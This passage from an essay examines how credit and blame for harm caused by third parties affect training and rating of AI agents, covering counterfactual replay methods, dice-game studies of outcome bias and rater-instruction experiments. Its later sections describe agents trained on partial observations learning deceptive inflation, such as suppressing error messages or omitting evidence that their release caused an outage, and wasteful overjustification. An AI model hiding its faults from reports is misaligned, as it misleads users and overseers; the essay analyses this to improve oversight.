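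These tasks suit the method well, since most actions are irrelevant and most variation is noise. Replays also take computing time. With one replay per run, each run took twice as many simulated steps, but training needed about a quarter as many runs. In a task where one wrong action among as many as 25 ended the run, the method needed 16 replays per run. There it learned from fewer runs than competing methods but didn't use less simulation overall.

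The choice of replacement actions matters as much as the choice of default does in difference rewards. In a small maze, an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. When random moves replaced its actions, nearly every step received similar credit. When the replacements came from a navigator that could find the way but ignored walls, the steps after the door received almost no credit, because the navigator would have taken them anyway.

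Replays must also treat third parties correctly. The method reuses a chance event from the original run only if the replay has the same situation and the same action, and otherwise draws a new one. Suppose the agent ships in variant A and the site goes down. If the simulator's record of the situation includes the colleague's mistake, the outage also happens in the replay where the agent holds back, and shipping earns +5. If the record omits the mistake, the replay draws the outage afresh, with a one in five chance of it happening, and shipping earns −7, a penalty for harm the agent could not have prevented. Over many runs the errors cancel and the average is again +5, but the method loses much of its advantage over an ordinary reward.

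The scores for shipping when an outage follows are:

| Method | Variant A | Variant B | What it needs to know about the colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result rating | −20 | −20 | Nothing |
| Difference reward | +10 | −20 | What they did in this run |
| COMA | +5 | −10 | What they did in this run |
| Skill term | +5 | +2 | How often they make the error |
| Counterfactual Shapley | +5 | −10 | What they did in this run |

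All four methods correct the unfair penalty in variant A. In variant B, only the skill term rewards a good decision that ended badly, because it averages over the actions the colleague might have taken rather than holding the colleague's actual action fixed. It is the closest of the four to a decision rating.

### Replaying the work of language-model agents

Since 2025, researchers have applied the same ideas to agents built on language models. A coding agent works in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a computer system, so its developer can save the sandbox halfway through a task and try a different action from that point.

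In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) replay each run from up to four points. At each point they restore the saved sandbox, have the agent take a different action, and let it finish the job. The credit for the original action is the difference between the original outcome and the new one, where 1 means that the final code passed the tests and 0 means that it failed. A model with 14 billion parameters trained this way solved 41.7% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. A comparison model trained for the same time with GRPO, a standard method that gives every action in a run the same credit, solved 36.7%.

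A gain of five points for the same training time suggests that the extra runs are worth the time they take. But the researchers used only training tasks that behaved consistently when rerun, because they couldn't tell what one action changed in a sandbox that behaves differently each time. As a result, they screened out the colleagues and failing services before training started.

A language model picks each word partly by chance, so even in a consistent sandbox, a replay may end differently because of a later choice unrelated to the action under test. Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Same Luck, Different Choice*, solve this by saving the random numbers the model used and reusing them after the changed decision. If the decision made no difference, the replay usually ends the same way and the credit is zero.

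They checked the credit for 1,036 decisions by search agents against estimates from 128 runs per decision. Among the decisions that mattered, GRPO's credit had the wrong sign 31.8% of the time, so it discouraged a good decision or encouraged a bad one. Credit from replays with fresh random numbers had the wrong sign 21.7% of the time, compared with 6.9% for replays with the saved numbers. On seven question-answering benchmarks, the new method raised average accuracy over GRPO from 37.4% to 42.7% for a smaller model and from 42.0% to 46.5% for a larger one.

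The 31.8% figure is the best measurement here of how badly a single result can misdirect training, but it doesn't involve a third party. The agents searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia, so the only randomness came from the agents themselves. When the researchers swapped 30% of the retrieved passages at random, the original run and its replay matched less closely, though the method still beat replays with fresh random numbers by 1.7 points. Live web searches and services that keep a record of earlier requests would also weaken the match unless the developer saved their responses.

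In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) assign credit within teams of agents using C3, a method that replaces one message at a time and reruns everything that came after it. If a research agent sent a wrong figure to a writing agent, C3 would have the research agent write other messages and see how the report turned out with each. Deleting the research agent instead would give the writer an input it never receives in normal work, and Chen, Sun and colleagues show that this shifts the credit by an amount that no number of extra runs can remove.

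C3 ranked alternative messages well with only four runs per message. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference built from 16 separate runs, which is close to the limit because two such references had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other. Rankings from a critic trained on the same data had a correlation of 0.29 with the reference. A two-agent team trained with C3 solved 82.8% of a set of 500 math problems, compared with 74.5% for a team whose members all got the same credit.

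The results were weaker for longer chains. Chen and colleagues split the reruns of each message into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the alternatives in the same order. For the first message, the correlation was 0.64 in a chain of two agents, 0.15 in a chain of five and 0.01 in a chain of ten, where the first message hardly affected the final answer. Another problem is the computation required, which grows with the length of the run and the number of messages, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026). The survey found no other method among those it reviewed that estimated counterfactual credit for single messages.

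Chen and colleagues guarantee that a rerun can be trusted only if everything that affects what happens next is either in the record or drawn afresh from the right probabilities. In the website example, the colleague's bad setting fails this condition unless the company logs changes to its configuration and can restore them.

### When the shared result is enough

*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) studies systems in which several agents answer a question, a router picks one answer, and only that answer earns a reward. It proves that subtracting from an agent's reward any quantity that the agent's own answer doesn't affect leaves its average training update unchanged. Difference rewards subtract such a quantity, so an agent can't learn anything from them that it wouldn't eventually learn from the shared reward, though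 they can reduce the noise in its updates.

In the researchers' experiments with math questions, a difference-style reward performed no differently from the shared reward for teams of three agents. With nine agents, it did better in 24 of 30 comparisons. It also allowed faster training. When they doubled the learning rate that had worked best for the shared reward, 4 of 10 agents trained on the shared reward collapsed, but none trained on the difference-style reward did. Each extra agent adds random variation to the shared reward, and a colleague or an unreliable service would presumably do the same.

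Ben-Gal and Tong also show a problem with rewarding only the agent whose answer was picked. Suppose two agents are both right and the router picks the first one 80% of the time. The first agent gets an average reward of 0.8, although the system would have been right without it. Agents trained this way learn to get picked, which isn't always the same as helping. A user who rates whichever agent they happened to deal with creates a similar incentive.

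Some developers have decided that giving each agent separate credit isn't worth the effort. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trains every agent in a team on one collective score, and notes that PPO trained only on the team's reward had matched COMA-like methods on the same StarCraft tests. *s³* (2026) also gives every action in a team the same credit, but compares several independent teams working on the same problem.

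Comparing teams in this way removes some of the effect of third-party harm on their ratings. If a payment service is down while every team works on a task, all of them lose the same amount and none looks worse than the others. But if a colleague breaks only one team's site, that team still gets the blame. The comparison also needs several attempts at the same task, while a user's website gets only one release, one outage and one rating.

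### What a star rating leaves out

If a reward model's input includes the agent's log and the outage but not the colleague's edit, the model has to give variants A and B the same score, and no formula applied afterwards can distinguish them. If the two variants were equally common, its best estimate of the difference reward would be the average of +10 and −20, which is −5. That would penalize the agent in variant A, where it deserves credit, and penalize it too little in variant B.

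A company could get some of the missing information by loading the old version of the site in a test copy, with the colleague's setting in place, and checking whether the site stays up. If it does, the release was one of the causes. Estimating the skill term takes less detail about each run but much more data, because the developer has to know how often releases like this one encounter bad settings.

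Even with a perfect replay, these methods need the difference between two rewards, and the user has rated only the original outcome. Automated tests can score the replay as easily as the original. But when the reward comes from people, a reward model has to estimate how the user would have rated the replay, and it is trained on ratings that may already misplace blame.

Suppose users in variant A give one star when the agent ships and the site goes down. If the agent holds back and the site still goes down, they give three stars, because in that case they notice that the colleague was responsible. The difference reward for shipping is 1 − 3 = −2, although shipping made the result better. The replay correctly shows that the outage would have happened anyway, but the agent is still penalized because the error is in the ratings.

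## Whether people blame an AI for harm that others caused

A developer needs to know how often people blame the wrong party when they rate an AI. The simplest experiments on this use dice. Everyone can see that a player doesn't control how a die lands, so anyone who blames a player for the roll is blaming them for bad luck.

### Punishing a bad roll

In *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a "Trembling Hand" Game* (Cushman, Dreber and colleagues, 2009), one player divided $10 by choosing and rolling one of three dice. The selfish die gave the roller all the money on four of its six faces, an even split on one, and nothing on the last. The fair die usually produced an even split, and the generous die usually gave everything to the other player. Each die could produce all three results, so a roller who chose the fair die could still get all $10.

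The other player could then add up to $9 to the roller's earnings or take up to $9 away, at no cost to themselves. Before learning what had happened, they wrote down a response to every combination of die and result, so the researchers had answers even for unlikely combinations.

The 30 players in this role cared more about the result than about the roller's choice. On average, they gave the roller $4.29 less after a selfish result than after an even split, but only $1.47 less when the roller chose the selfish die instead of the fair one. Eleven players responded to the result alone and 14 to both, but none responded to the choice of die alone.

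Another 30 rollers had to use a die on which the three results were equally likely, and a selfish result still cost them $2.17. Penalizing them is like blaming the agent in variant A, where nothing it did could affect the outage. But the other players may just have wanted to even out the money, since the roller had received all of it. An AI agent doesn't profit from an outage, so users don't have that reason to penalize it.

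Evening out the money can't explain the remaining $2.12, which rollers lost only when they had some influence over the odds. They were in much the same position as the agent in variant B, which can lower the risk of an outage by checking first or holding back.

Cushman and colleagues suggest that people punish accidents out of a habit that usually makes sense, because punishment can teach someone to be more careful. If so, luck should matter less when people aren't trying to teach anyone. *To Punish or to Leave* (Martin and Cushman, 2015) tested this with a similar game for $4, using a selfish die and a fair one. Some players could add or take away up to $2, while others could keep the same roller for another round or switch to a new one.

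| | Responded to the choice of die | Responded to the result |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or taking away money | 14 of 31 | 14 of 31 |
| Keeping or leaving the roller | 24 of 31 | 8 of 31 |

Players choosing a partner went mostly by the roller's choice of die, which is sensible because the choice is a better guide than the result to what the roller will do next. But the samples were small, and the difference between the two groups in how many players responded to the result was significant only when the researchers left out players who gave the same response every time, or added hypothetical answers from the rollers.

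Developers use ratings both to correct an agent and to decide which version to keep. A user who gives one star after an outage may still be willing to use the agent again, and that willingness may be better evidence than the rating of how well the agent chose. This is one reason to consider asking raters a different question.

### Judges with nothing to lose

In both games, the people who punished had also lost money, like a user whose site has gone down. Paid annotators lose nothing, so they might judge more fairly. In *The Dice are Cast* (Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Kareev, 2010), 80 people judged a game they did not play. In each round, three computer players each bought a die and rolled it, and the team won if the rolls added up to more than 10. Dice that tended to roll higher cost more, so a selfish player would buy a cheap one and rely on the others. The judges saw each player's die and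 roll, then gave credit for a win or blame for a loss on a scale from 0 to 10.

Overall, the choice of die influenced the judges more than the roll did. The researchers also gave 45 of the judges extra cases designed to separate the two influences, and classified 29 as judging by the choice and 16 by the roll.

Most of this apparent advantage for paid annotators came from wins. When judges gave credit, the choice of die explained 6.6% of the variation in their ratings and the roll explained 1.9%. When they gave blame, the choice explained 2.7% and the roll 3.2%, so after a loss, outside judges gave luck at least as much weight as the player's choice.

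The two studies also used different measures, since Cushman and colleagues' players moved money while these judges rated responsibility. Brownback and Kuhn (2019) made a fairer comparison in *Understanding Outcome Bias* by having both affected players and outsiders punish people in the same game. An employer would win $6 if a six-sided die landed on a winning number. The employer started with one winning number, and a worker could buy up to four more for 50 cents each. The employer saw exactly how many the worker had bought and could then pay to reduce the worker's earnings by up to $4.

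The employer already knew from the purchase how much the worker had done to help, and the roll added nothing to that. Yet after the same purchase, employers who lost took away 67 cents more than employers who won. Each extra number a worker bought reduced the punishment by 36 cents, so an unlucky roll raised the punishment as much as buying almost two fewer numbers.

Another group of employers had to decide on the punishment before they saw the roll. They gave more weight to what the worker had done, reducing the punishment by 57 cents for each number the worker bought. The difference between 57 and 36 cents fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.08).

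The outsiders were 99 people recruited online who had no stake in the roll. They punished less than the employers did. They took 28 cents more from unlucky workers than from lucky ones, and 20 cents less for each number a worker bought. An unlucky roll therefore cost a worker as much as buying 1.4 fewer numbers, compared with 1.9 among employers. When Brownback and Kuhn measured the bias in standard deviations of effort, it was 1.4 standard deviations in both groups.

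A developer who replaces harmed users with paid annotators should therefore expect ratings that are milder but may be nearly as biased. The mildness wouldn't help much, because a reward model trained on these ratings would still reward avoiding bad luck more than taking a good deal of extra care.

Luck also changed what people thought of the worker in general. Another 100 outsiders saw one round and guessed how many numbers the worker bought on average across the whole session. Their guesses were 0.16 higher when the roll had been lucky. Someone who has just seen an outage follow an agent's release may likewise decide the agent is careless and judge its next job more harshly.

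Few employers tried to protect themselves from this bias. When they could choose whether to see the roll before deciding, about 90% looked when it was free, and 30% looked even when it cost them 25 cents.

Workers seemed to understand the bias better. When they could decide whether the employer saw the roll in time, they showed 85% of lucky rolls and 46% of unlucky ones, and showing a lucky roll reduced the punishment by about 44 cents. An AI agent often writes the user's only account of what it did. If users judge by luck, training on their ratings could teach the agent to report good results prominently and leave out bad ones.

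These experiments resemble the website example in one respect, because the judges knew what the rated party had chosen and could see that chance determined the rest. But a player annoyed by a die roll has nobody but the rated party to blame, while a user whose colleague typed in a bad setting might blame the colleague and excuse the agent.

### When an AI shares the story with other causes

*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) used the weather as the outside cause. Each of the 513 participants read one of twelve versions of a story about Jarvis, who manages a farm's potato fields and uses a fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot that could make its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or didn't. Then either a dry season left many people seriously ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertilizer and nobody suffered. Participants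 rated Jarvis's blame from 1 to 7.

Blame depended much more on what Jarvis knew than on what the weather did. When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company. They even blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did, which Stuart and Kneer call an inverse outcome effect. One of their explanations is that serious harm makes people look for a human who is really responsible. They warn that a robot trained on such blame could learn to prefer options with a higher risk of harm.

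That would make the ratings too lenient, which is the opposite of the problem discussed so far. But the evidence is thin. The robot's drop in blame was barely significant when it knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.078), and all the data came from one story. The finding that people blamed the robot less than a human after real harm is firmer. *Intelligence brings responsibility*, a study of AI driving assistants, found something similar. Participants rated an active assistant as clearly less responsible than the driver after a crash, but about equally responsible when there was no crash.

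In one of the stories in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, an AI tells a human to make some money, and the human decides to do it by hacking bank accounts. Participants gave the human about 94 points of blame out of 100. They gave the AI about 25, even though it had neither suggested the crime nor taken part in it. When the roles were reversed and the AI did the hacking, the human who had given the same harmless instruction got about 50. Participants therefore put some blame on whoever gave the instruction, but they blamed the AI about half as much as the human in that role.

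Another story added a third party, a developer that had released the AI without security tests. Participants then blamed the user less, but their judgments of the AI hardly changed. If this holds more widely, telling a user about a colleague's mistake might do little to reduce how much the user blames the agent. However, the AI in this story had hacked the bank accounts itself, so participants had good reason to keep blaming it.

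Other people had more chance to escape blame in Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, where 199 mock jurors divided fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. Each juror judged two of four cases. The share of judgments that gave the AI any fault at all varied widely:

| Case | Judgments that gave the AI some fault |
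|---|---|
| A weight-loss plan | 9.5% |
| A fake kidnapping with a cloned voice | 15.6% |
| Lost business data | 37.1% |
| A leaked manuscript | 39.6% |

The researchers wrote the first two cases so that the company did not contribute to the harm, and the last two so that it did. In the data-loss case, an AI deleted a business's files, as a coding agent might, but most jurors assigned the AI no fault.

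These jurors were better prepared to assign blame than most users. They had learned simple legal tests of fault, including whether the harm would have happened without each party. Their form also listed everyone they might blame, while a star rating lists only the agent.

The jurors' next judgments suggest that this difference matters. The researchers told them that an AI can't bear legal fault and took the AI off the form. In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, jurors now gave a larger share to the victim or the user, although they could have given all of the AI's share to the company. Much of this came from jurors scaling up everyone's share in proportion, but in 26 judgments the increase was more than proportional. The shares had to add up to 100%, so jurors had to reassign the AI's share. Users who give star ratings face no such rule, but if they want to blame someone for an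 outage, the agent is the only one they can rate.

### A car with two drivers

More of these experiments are about self-driving cars than about any other kind of AI. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) is the most useful one here. It describes cars with a main driver and a backup driver who could take over. Either driver could be a human or a machine. In every story, the car killed a pedestrian. In some, the main driver was on a safe course when the backup driver took over and swerved into the pedestrian. In others, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the backup driver failed to step in.

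Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100. The first study had 786 participants, and 382 people judged cars shared by a human and a machine in the second. The machine's average ratings were:

| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Only the other driver made a mistake | 18.7 | 21.4 |
| Both made a mistake, with a human as main driver | 53.4 | 48.5 |
| Both made a mistake, with the machine as main driver | 57.2 | 59.5 |
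| Machines did all the driving and made the mistake | 68.0 | 75.6 |

People still gave a machine that had driven safely about 20 points of blame when someone else's mistake killed a pedestrian. Of these results, this one comes closest to an agent being blamed for what a third party did. Human drivers who had done nothing wrong got two or three points more, so this isn't a special prejudice against machines. Some of the 20 points may also come from careless use of the scale, since errors in a rating that should be zero can only raise it.

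People blamed the machine 11 to 27 points less when a human driver was also at fault, although the machine had driven just as badly. When both made mistakes, the human received about 17 points more blame than the machine in both studies, but only 2.6 points more in a later study with 2,000 people, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Awad and colleagues worry that juries will be too forgiving of faulty automation if there is a human in the car to blame.

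Later studies partly support this. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* found that people chiefly blamed the human driver even when they accepted that the driver had become less able to prevent the crash. But a study described in the Society for Risk Analysis' *People blame a vehicle’s automated system more than its driver* found that people were more likely to blame the automation and its manufacturer.

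People blame a machine more when they compare it with a human in a similar crash than when they compare it with a human in the same car. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that people made allowances for difficult situations but still blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, trial judges also assigned more liability to a self-driving vehicle than to one with a human driver for an identical accident.

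Part of the reason may be that people expect more of a machine. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023), in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, trace blame to what people believe an automated vehicle can do. Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, make the related legal argument that after almost any crash, someone can say an automated car should have avoided it.

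The same could happen to coding agents as they improve. A user who thinks an agent can do almost anything may expect it to notice a colleague's bad setting, even if the agent had no access to the configuration. Sometimes this expectation is fair, as when an agent in variant B could easily have checked the setting.

### Which way users are likely to err

The evidence suggests that users will blame an AI too much when they see a bad result but not the mistake someone else made. Bad luck strongly affected people's judgments in the dice games, even when the judges had lost nothing, and the safe driver's 20 points suggest that an AI can lose some credit even when another party's mistake is obvious. Many users won't know about the other mistake, just as the first news stories about the Cruise crash blamed only the robotaxi.

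People can make the opposite error when the AI also did something wrong and there is a human to blame. Suppose the agent in variant B ships without checking, although it knows that colleagues leave bad settings before half of all releases. A user who finds the colleague's mistake may then forgive the agent's bad decision. The two errors affect different cases, so they won't reliably cancel out. They could lead users to penalize careful agents for colleagues' hidden mistakes and excuse careless agents when those mistakes are visible.

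None of these experiments collected ratings of an AI agent's work the way developers do. A user's rating may also not reflect how much they blame the agent. They might hold the colleague entirely responsible and still give the agent one star because the site is down, or blame the agent a little and give it four stars because the fix was good.

A direct test would show people records of the same agent shipping the same fix, followed at random by no outage, the outage in variant A or the outage in variant B. Some participants would see the colleague's edit and others wouldn't. Some, like users, would lose money when the site went down, while others, like annotators, would get a flat fee. Everyone would then rate the agent from one to five stars.

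Variant A would be the clearest test. If the record shows the colleague's mistake and people still give the agent fewer stars than when the site stays up, the difference is misplaced blame. Repeating the test with a human developer shipping the fix would show whether people treat an AI differently. In variant B, the experimenters could also vary whether the agent checked the configuration, to see whether people who know about the colleague's mistake still notice when the agent failed to check.

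## Whether instructions and better records change how raters judge

A developer whose raters blame the wrong party could train them, ask them a different question, or show them more of what happened. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried versions of all three in the delivery game, where people compare short clips of a van crossing a grid. They wanted people to judge either by regret (how far the van's moves fell short of the best available ones) or by partial return (the rewards it collected, including those due to luck), without changing what people valued.

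Each of the five experiments had a control group that got no steering. The table shows how often people preferred the clip with the lower regret. The clips differed between experiments, so only the two figures in the same row are comparable.

| What the researchers changed | People in each group | Control group | Group steered towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the regret figure | 42 and 43 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
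| Trained people in the same game | 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Trained people, then switched games | 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Changed the question | 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Changed the question in a game with chance | 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% |

Only the first two shifts were statistically significant (p < 0.01 for both).

### Showing raters the answer

In the first experiment, the screen showed the most money the van could have made from its starting point, the most it could still make after its moves, and the difference between them. The researchers labelled the difference "opportunity cost", and people used it without being told to. Another group saw each clip's partial return instead, and that group's agreement with partial return rose from 48.6% to 75.3%.

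This is good evidence that raters will follow a relevant number if they have one. But the researchers could calculate the number only because they had set the game's rewards themselves, and they present the experiment as a proof of concept. A developer who could calculate regret for every software release wouldn't need raters. Realistically, a developer might show raters one input to that calculation, such as how often releases on this site run into a bad setting, and the raters would still have to work out what follows from it.

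### Training raters

The second experiment taught people to calculate regret. They learned to find the "biggest possible final score", which is the score so far plus the most the van could still earn. They practised on several sets of clips, got feedback on their answers, and were told which mistakes to avoid, such as choosing a path only because its score so far was higher. They then judged 50 pairs on a new map and were asked outright which path had the highest "biggest possible final score". On a scale from 1 to 7, their average agreement with this rule for judging paths was 6.3, compared with 4.2 among people who learned to judge by partial return.

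This training would not carry over directly to cases involving third parties, because the "biggest possible final score" matches regret only because nothing in this game is left to chance. In variant B, a rater trained this way would judge the agent by the situation after the outage and mark it down for bad luck, even if shipping was the right decision. Raters of real agents would have to learn to average over what the colleague might have done, which is harder than the skill raters learned in this experiment.

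In the next experiment, people received the same training and then moved to a spaceship game with different rewards. Training in regret made no difference, while training in partial return raised agreement with partial return from 60.0% to 86.3%. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning regret and then a second game tired people out. Those people reported more trouble focusing than the partial return group, but their average was only 2.4 on a scale from 1 ("very easy") to 7 ("very difficult"). The researchers also suggest that training in regret had less to gain because the control group already agreed with regret 73% of the time. That explanation seems at least as likely to me.

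Rewards learned from the regret group's choices produced near-optimal behaviour more often than rewards learned from the control group's. Still, a developer whose raters judge both database migrations and travel bookings can't assume that one course of training will cover both.

### Changing the question

Rewording a question is much easier than training people. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" and another group answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The second wording made no measurable difference. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" did move people towards judging by results, raising agreement with partial return from 54.8% to 65.2% (p < 0.05).

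Other wordings might work better. The researchers chose theirs by a ranked vote among themselves. One option they rejected was to ask which path an expert would be more likely to take. That question might suit a coding agent, since experienced reviewers have some idea of what a good engineer would do.

The last experiment is the closest to harm by a third party because it added chance. A van that entered a tunnel came out of another one picked at random. Entering was a good gamble far from the destination and a bad one close to it, so a van could choose well and still end up somewhere worse. Similarly, an agent can make a sensible decision to ship and then run into a bad setting. Scoring the van by the change in expected return penalizes it for bad luck, while scoring it by regret does not.

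Asking about better decision-making didn't help here either. Agreement with regret fell by about five points, though the fall wasn't significant. A third group answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which the researchers had written to steer people towards change in expected return. It had no significant effect of that kind, but it did shift people significantly towards regret. (The paper gives the p-value as below 0.05 in one place and below 0.01 in another.)

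Perhaps "start with" made people imagine themselves at the beginning, before anyone knew where the tunnel led, but that is only a guess. The researchers hadn't predicted the result, and they compared two new questions with the control under more than one preference model. Making several comparisons raises the chance that one will look significant by luck. I would test the wording again before using it.

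Without any steering, the control group's choices in this game agreed with change in expected return 67.8% of the time and with regret 65.9% of the time. These rates are too close to show whether people excused unlucky vans, particularly because the two models can disagree only when at least one of the clips enters a tunnel.

### What ten people can show

The statistical tests counted judgments, not people. Ten people who each judge 50 pairs produce 500 judgments, but somebody with an odd habit will repeat it 50 times. A standard correction divides the number of judgments by

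$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

where m is the number of judgments per person and ρ is how strongly one person's judgments resemble each other. If ρ is only 0.05, the 500 judgments carry about as much information as 145 from separate people.

After this correction, the 20-point shift from showing the regret figure would still be easy to distinguish from chance, but the 6.6-point gain from training might not be. By my rough calculation, a ρ of 0.05 would make the training gain hard to distinguish from chance.

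The failures are inconclusive for the same reason. Asking about better decision-making lowered agreement with regret by 1.2 points in the game without chance, but with the correction, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 13 points to a gain of about 10. The experiment therefore can't rule out a gain of about 10 points, which would be well worth having from changing a few words.

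The researchers also removed many participants, either for failing a comprehension test or for preferring a clip in which the van hit a sheep. In the first experiment on wording, they removed 33 of 60 people, including 13 of the 22 who answered the question about decision-making. In the training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group trained in regret. This probably made the control group look better, so training may have helped more than the table shows. But a developer collecting star ratings has no comprehension test, so its raters will include people like those removed here.

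### When the rater can't see who acted

Everyone in these experiments saw everything the van did, but a user whose site has gone down may see only the release and the outage. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when people rate behaviour they can only partly observe.

In their model, the rater sees some evidence, forms a belief about what happened, and scores the belief:

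$$P(o \succ o') = \text{logistic}\Big(\beta\big(\mathbb{E}_{s \sim B(\cdot \mid o)}[G(s)] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim B(\cdot \mid o')}[G(s)]\big)\Big)$$

Here o and o′ are what the rater sees of two runs, and s is everything that happened in a run. G(s) is how good the run was by the rater's own standards, and B(s | o) is the probability the rater gives to s after seeing o. The constant β measures how consistently the rater picks the run that seems better. Ordinary RLHF assumes that the rater saw all of s, so it learns how good each run looked and trains the agent to produce runs that look good.

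Suppose a reviewer wants to score only what the agent's release changed. That is +10 in variant A, where the outage would have happened anyway, and −20 in variant B, where the release set it off. The reviewer sees a release followed by an outage, and thinks there is a 40% chance that the release set it off. The score is then

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-20) = -2$$

in both variants. The reviewer has followed the instructions perfectly, and has still marked the agent down by 12 points in variant A and let it off 18 points in variant B. No rewording can fix this, because the evidence is the same in both cases. A reviewer who rates decisions has a similar problem if nothing shows whether the agent checked the configuration first.

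Lang and colleagues give an example in which the agent never learns to prefer the best action, however the rater chooses. There are three possible actions. The best one usually looks the same as a worse one, but occasionally looks like the third. If the rater favors the appearance that the first two share, the agent learns the worse of them, because it produces that appearance every time. If the rater favors the other appearance, the agent learns the third action.

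Accurate beliefs would help on average. If 40% of such outages really were variant B, the errors of +18 and −12 would cancel over many ratings. Lang and colleagues prove this more generally for a rater who knows exactly how the agent behaves and reasons perfectly, but they call those conditions unrealistic. The agent also changes during training, so a belief that was accurate last month may be wrong now.

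### An agent that proves its innocence

An agent trained to look good can go wrong in two ways. Lang and colleagues define them by comparing it with the agent that is truly best:

- Deceptive inflation: the agent looks better than the best agent, and raters overestimate its work by more on average.
- Overjustification: the agent's work is truly worse than the best agent's, but raters underestimate it by less on average.

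They prove that if ordinary RLHF produces an agent that isn't truly the best, raters must overestimate it more than they would the best agent, underestimate it less, or both. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater. For any run, the amount by which it looks better than it is equals the overestimate minus the underestimate. The trained agent looks at least as good as the best agent but is really worse, so this amount must be larger for the trained agent, which requires a larger overestimate or a smaller underestimate.

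Deceptive inflation is the more familiar danger. In the paper's example, an agent installing software learns to suppress error messages because the user takes a clean log as a good sign. In the website example, suppose the agent's release did cause the outage and a line in its report would reveal this. Including the line earns −20 and omitting it earns −2, so training favors omission by 18 points.

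Overjustification can happen even when the agent has done nothing wrong. In variant A, the reviewer's suspicion reduces the agent's score from +10 to −2. Suppose the agent can prove it didn't cause the outage by building a copy of the old site, showing that the copy also goes down, and writing up the comparison. This work delays the user's next job, which leaves them worse off by 4. With the proof, the agent scores 10 − 4 = 6 instead of −2, so training favors producing it even though the user would have been better off without it. The agent would gain from any proof that left the user worse off by less than 12.

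An agent trained like this might take screenshots before every release, ask colleagues to confirm in writing what they had changed, and attach a long report to a two-line fix. Similarly, in one of Lang and colleagues' mathematical examples, the agent takes a detour through places the rater can see, just to show that it didn't enter a bad place the rater can't see. In another, the agent hides bad luck it had no control over, and gives up reward to reveal good luck.

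Some proof is worth the effort. If the comparison leads the company to stop people from switching off the wrong server, the user may gain more than 4. Giving proof counts as overjustification only if it makes the agent's work worse overall.

The obvious remedy is to give reviewers records that the agent neither writes nor edits, such as the configuration history, the deployment log or the hosting company's status page. The agent then gains nothing by proving its innocence and can't hide much by leaving things out of its own report. Some misplaced blame will probably remain, since people who read Awad and colleagues' car stories still put some blame on a machine that had driven safely.

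Lang and colleagues also tried correcting for the rater's beliefs inside the learning algorithm. In four simulated cases, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour, while the corrected version found it in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. The algorithm had to be given the simulated rater's exact beliefs, and no human raters took part. For a company with thousands of users, showing the reviewer the configuration history seems much easier than modelling what each user suspects.

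### What developers have written down

Developers' published guidance on how their models should behave covers harm that passes through other people. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* treats harm that its model Claude does directly as generally worse than harm that comes about through a third party's free choice. It also holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does unasked than for what it is told to do.

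Like the legal rule on intervening acts, this distinction does little to excuse the coding agent in variant B, where the colleague only made a mistake. It applies better when the agent writes an ordinary script that somebody later uses to attack a competitor.

OpenAI updated its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version's idea of minimizing harm includes "accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions". By that standard, an agent's blame depends on whether it could have foreseen the colleague's mistake, so an agent that ships into a setting it had good reason to distrust has no excuse. The version that OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier listed "being misled by a third party" as a risk for the assistant to guard against and gave instructions hidden in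 a website as the example, so the attacker's guilt didn't excuse an assistant that followed them.

Both documents address the model, not the people who rate it. Anthropic wrote the constitution "with Claude as its primary audience", and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the Spec as "our public description of how we want our models to behave". They can still affect ratings indirectly. Anthropic uses the constitution in training and aims to keep its other guidance and training consistent with it, which should include its instructions to graders. But a principle about direct and indirect harm doesn't settle how many points a reviewer should take off for an outage.

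Giving raters the principles might not produce consistent scores either. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research showing that annotators have a lot of discretion in applying such principles and often do so differently. They also cite findings that people change their judgments when they think they are training an AI, sometimes overriding their own view to teach it a norm. Worked examples could narrow the differences if they covered hard cases, such as an outage with two causes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new Spec's examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, and so teach little about difficult cases.

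### A specimen form

The form below is an example based on these findings and would need testing before anyone relied on it. It covers variant B, in which there was a 10% chance of a bad setting and the agent could have checked.

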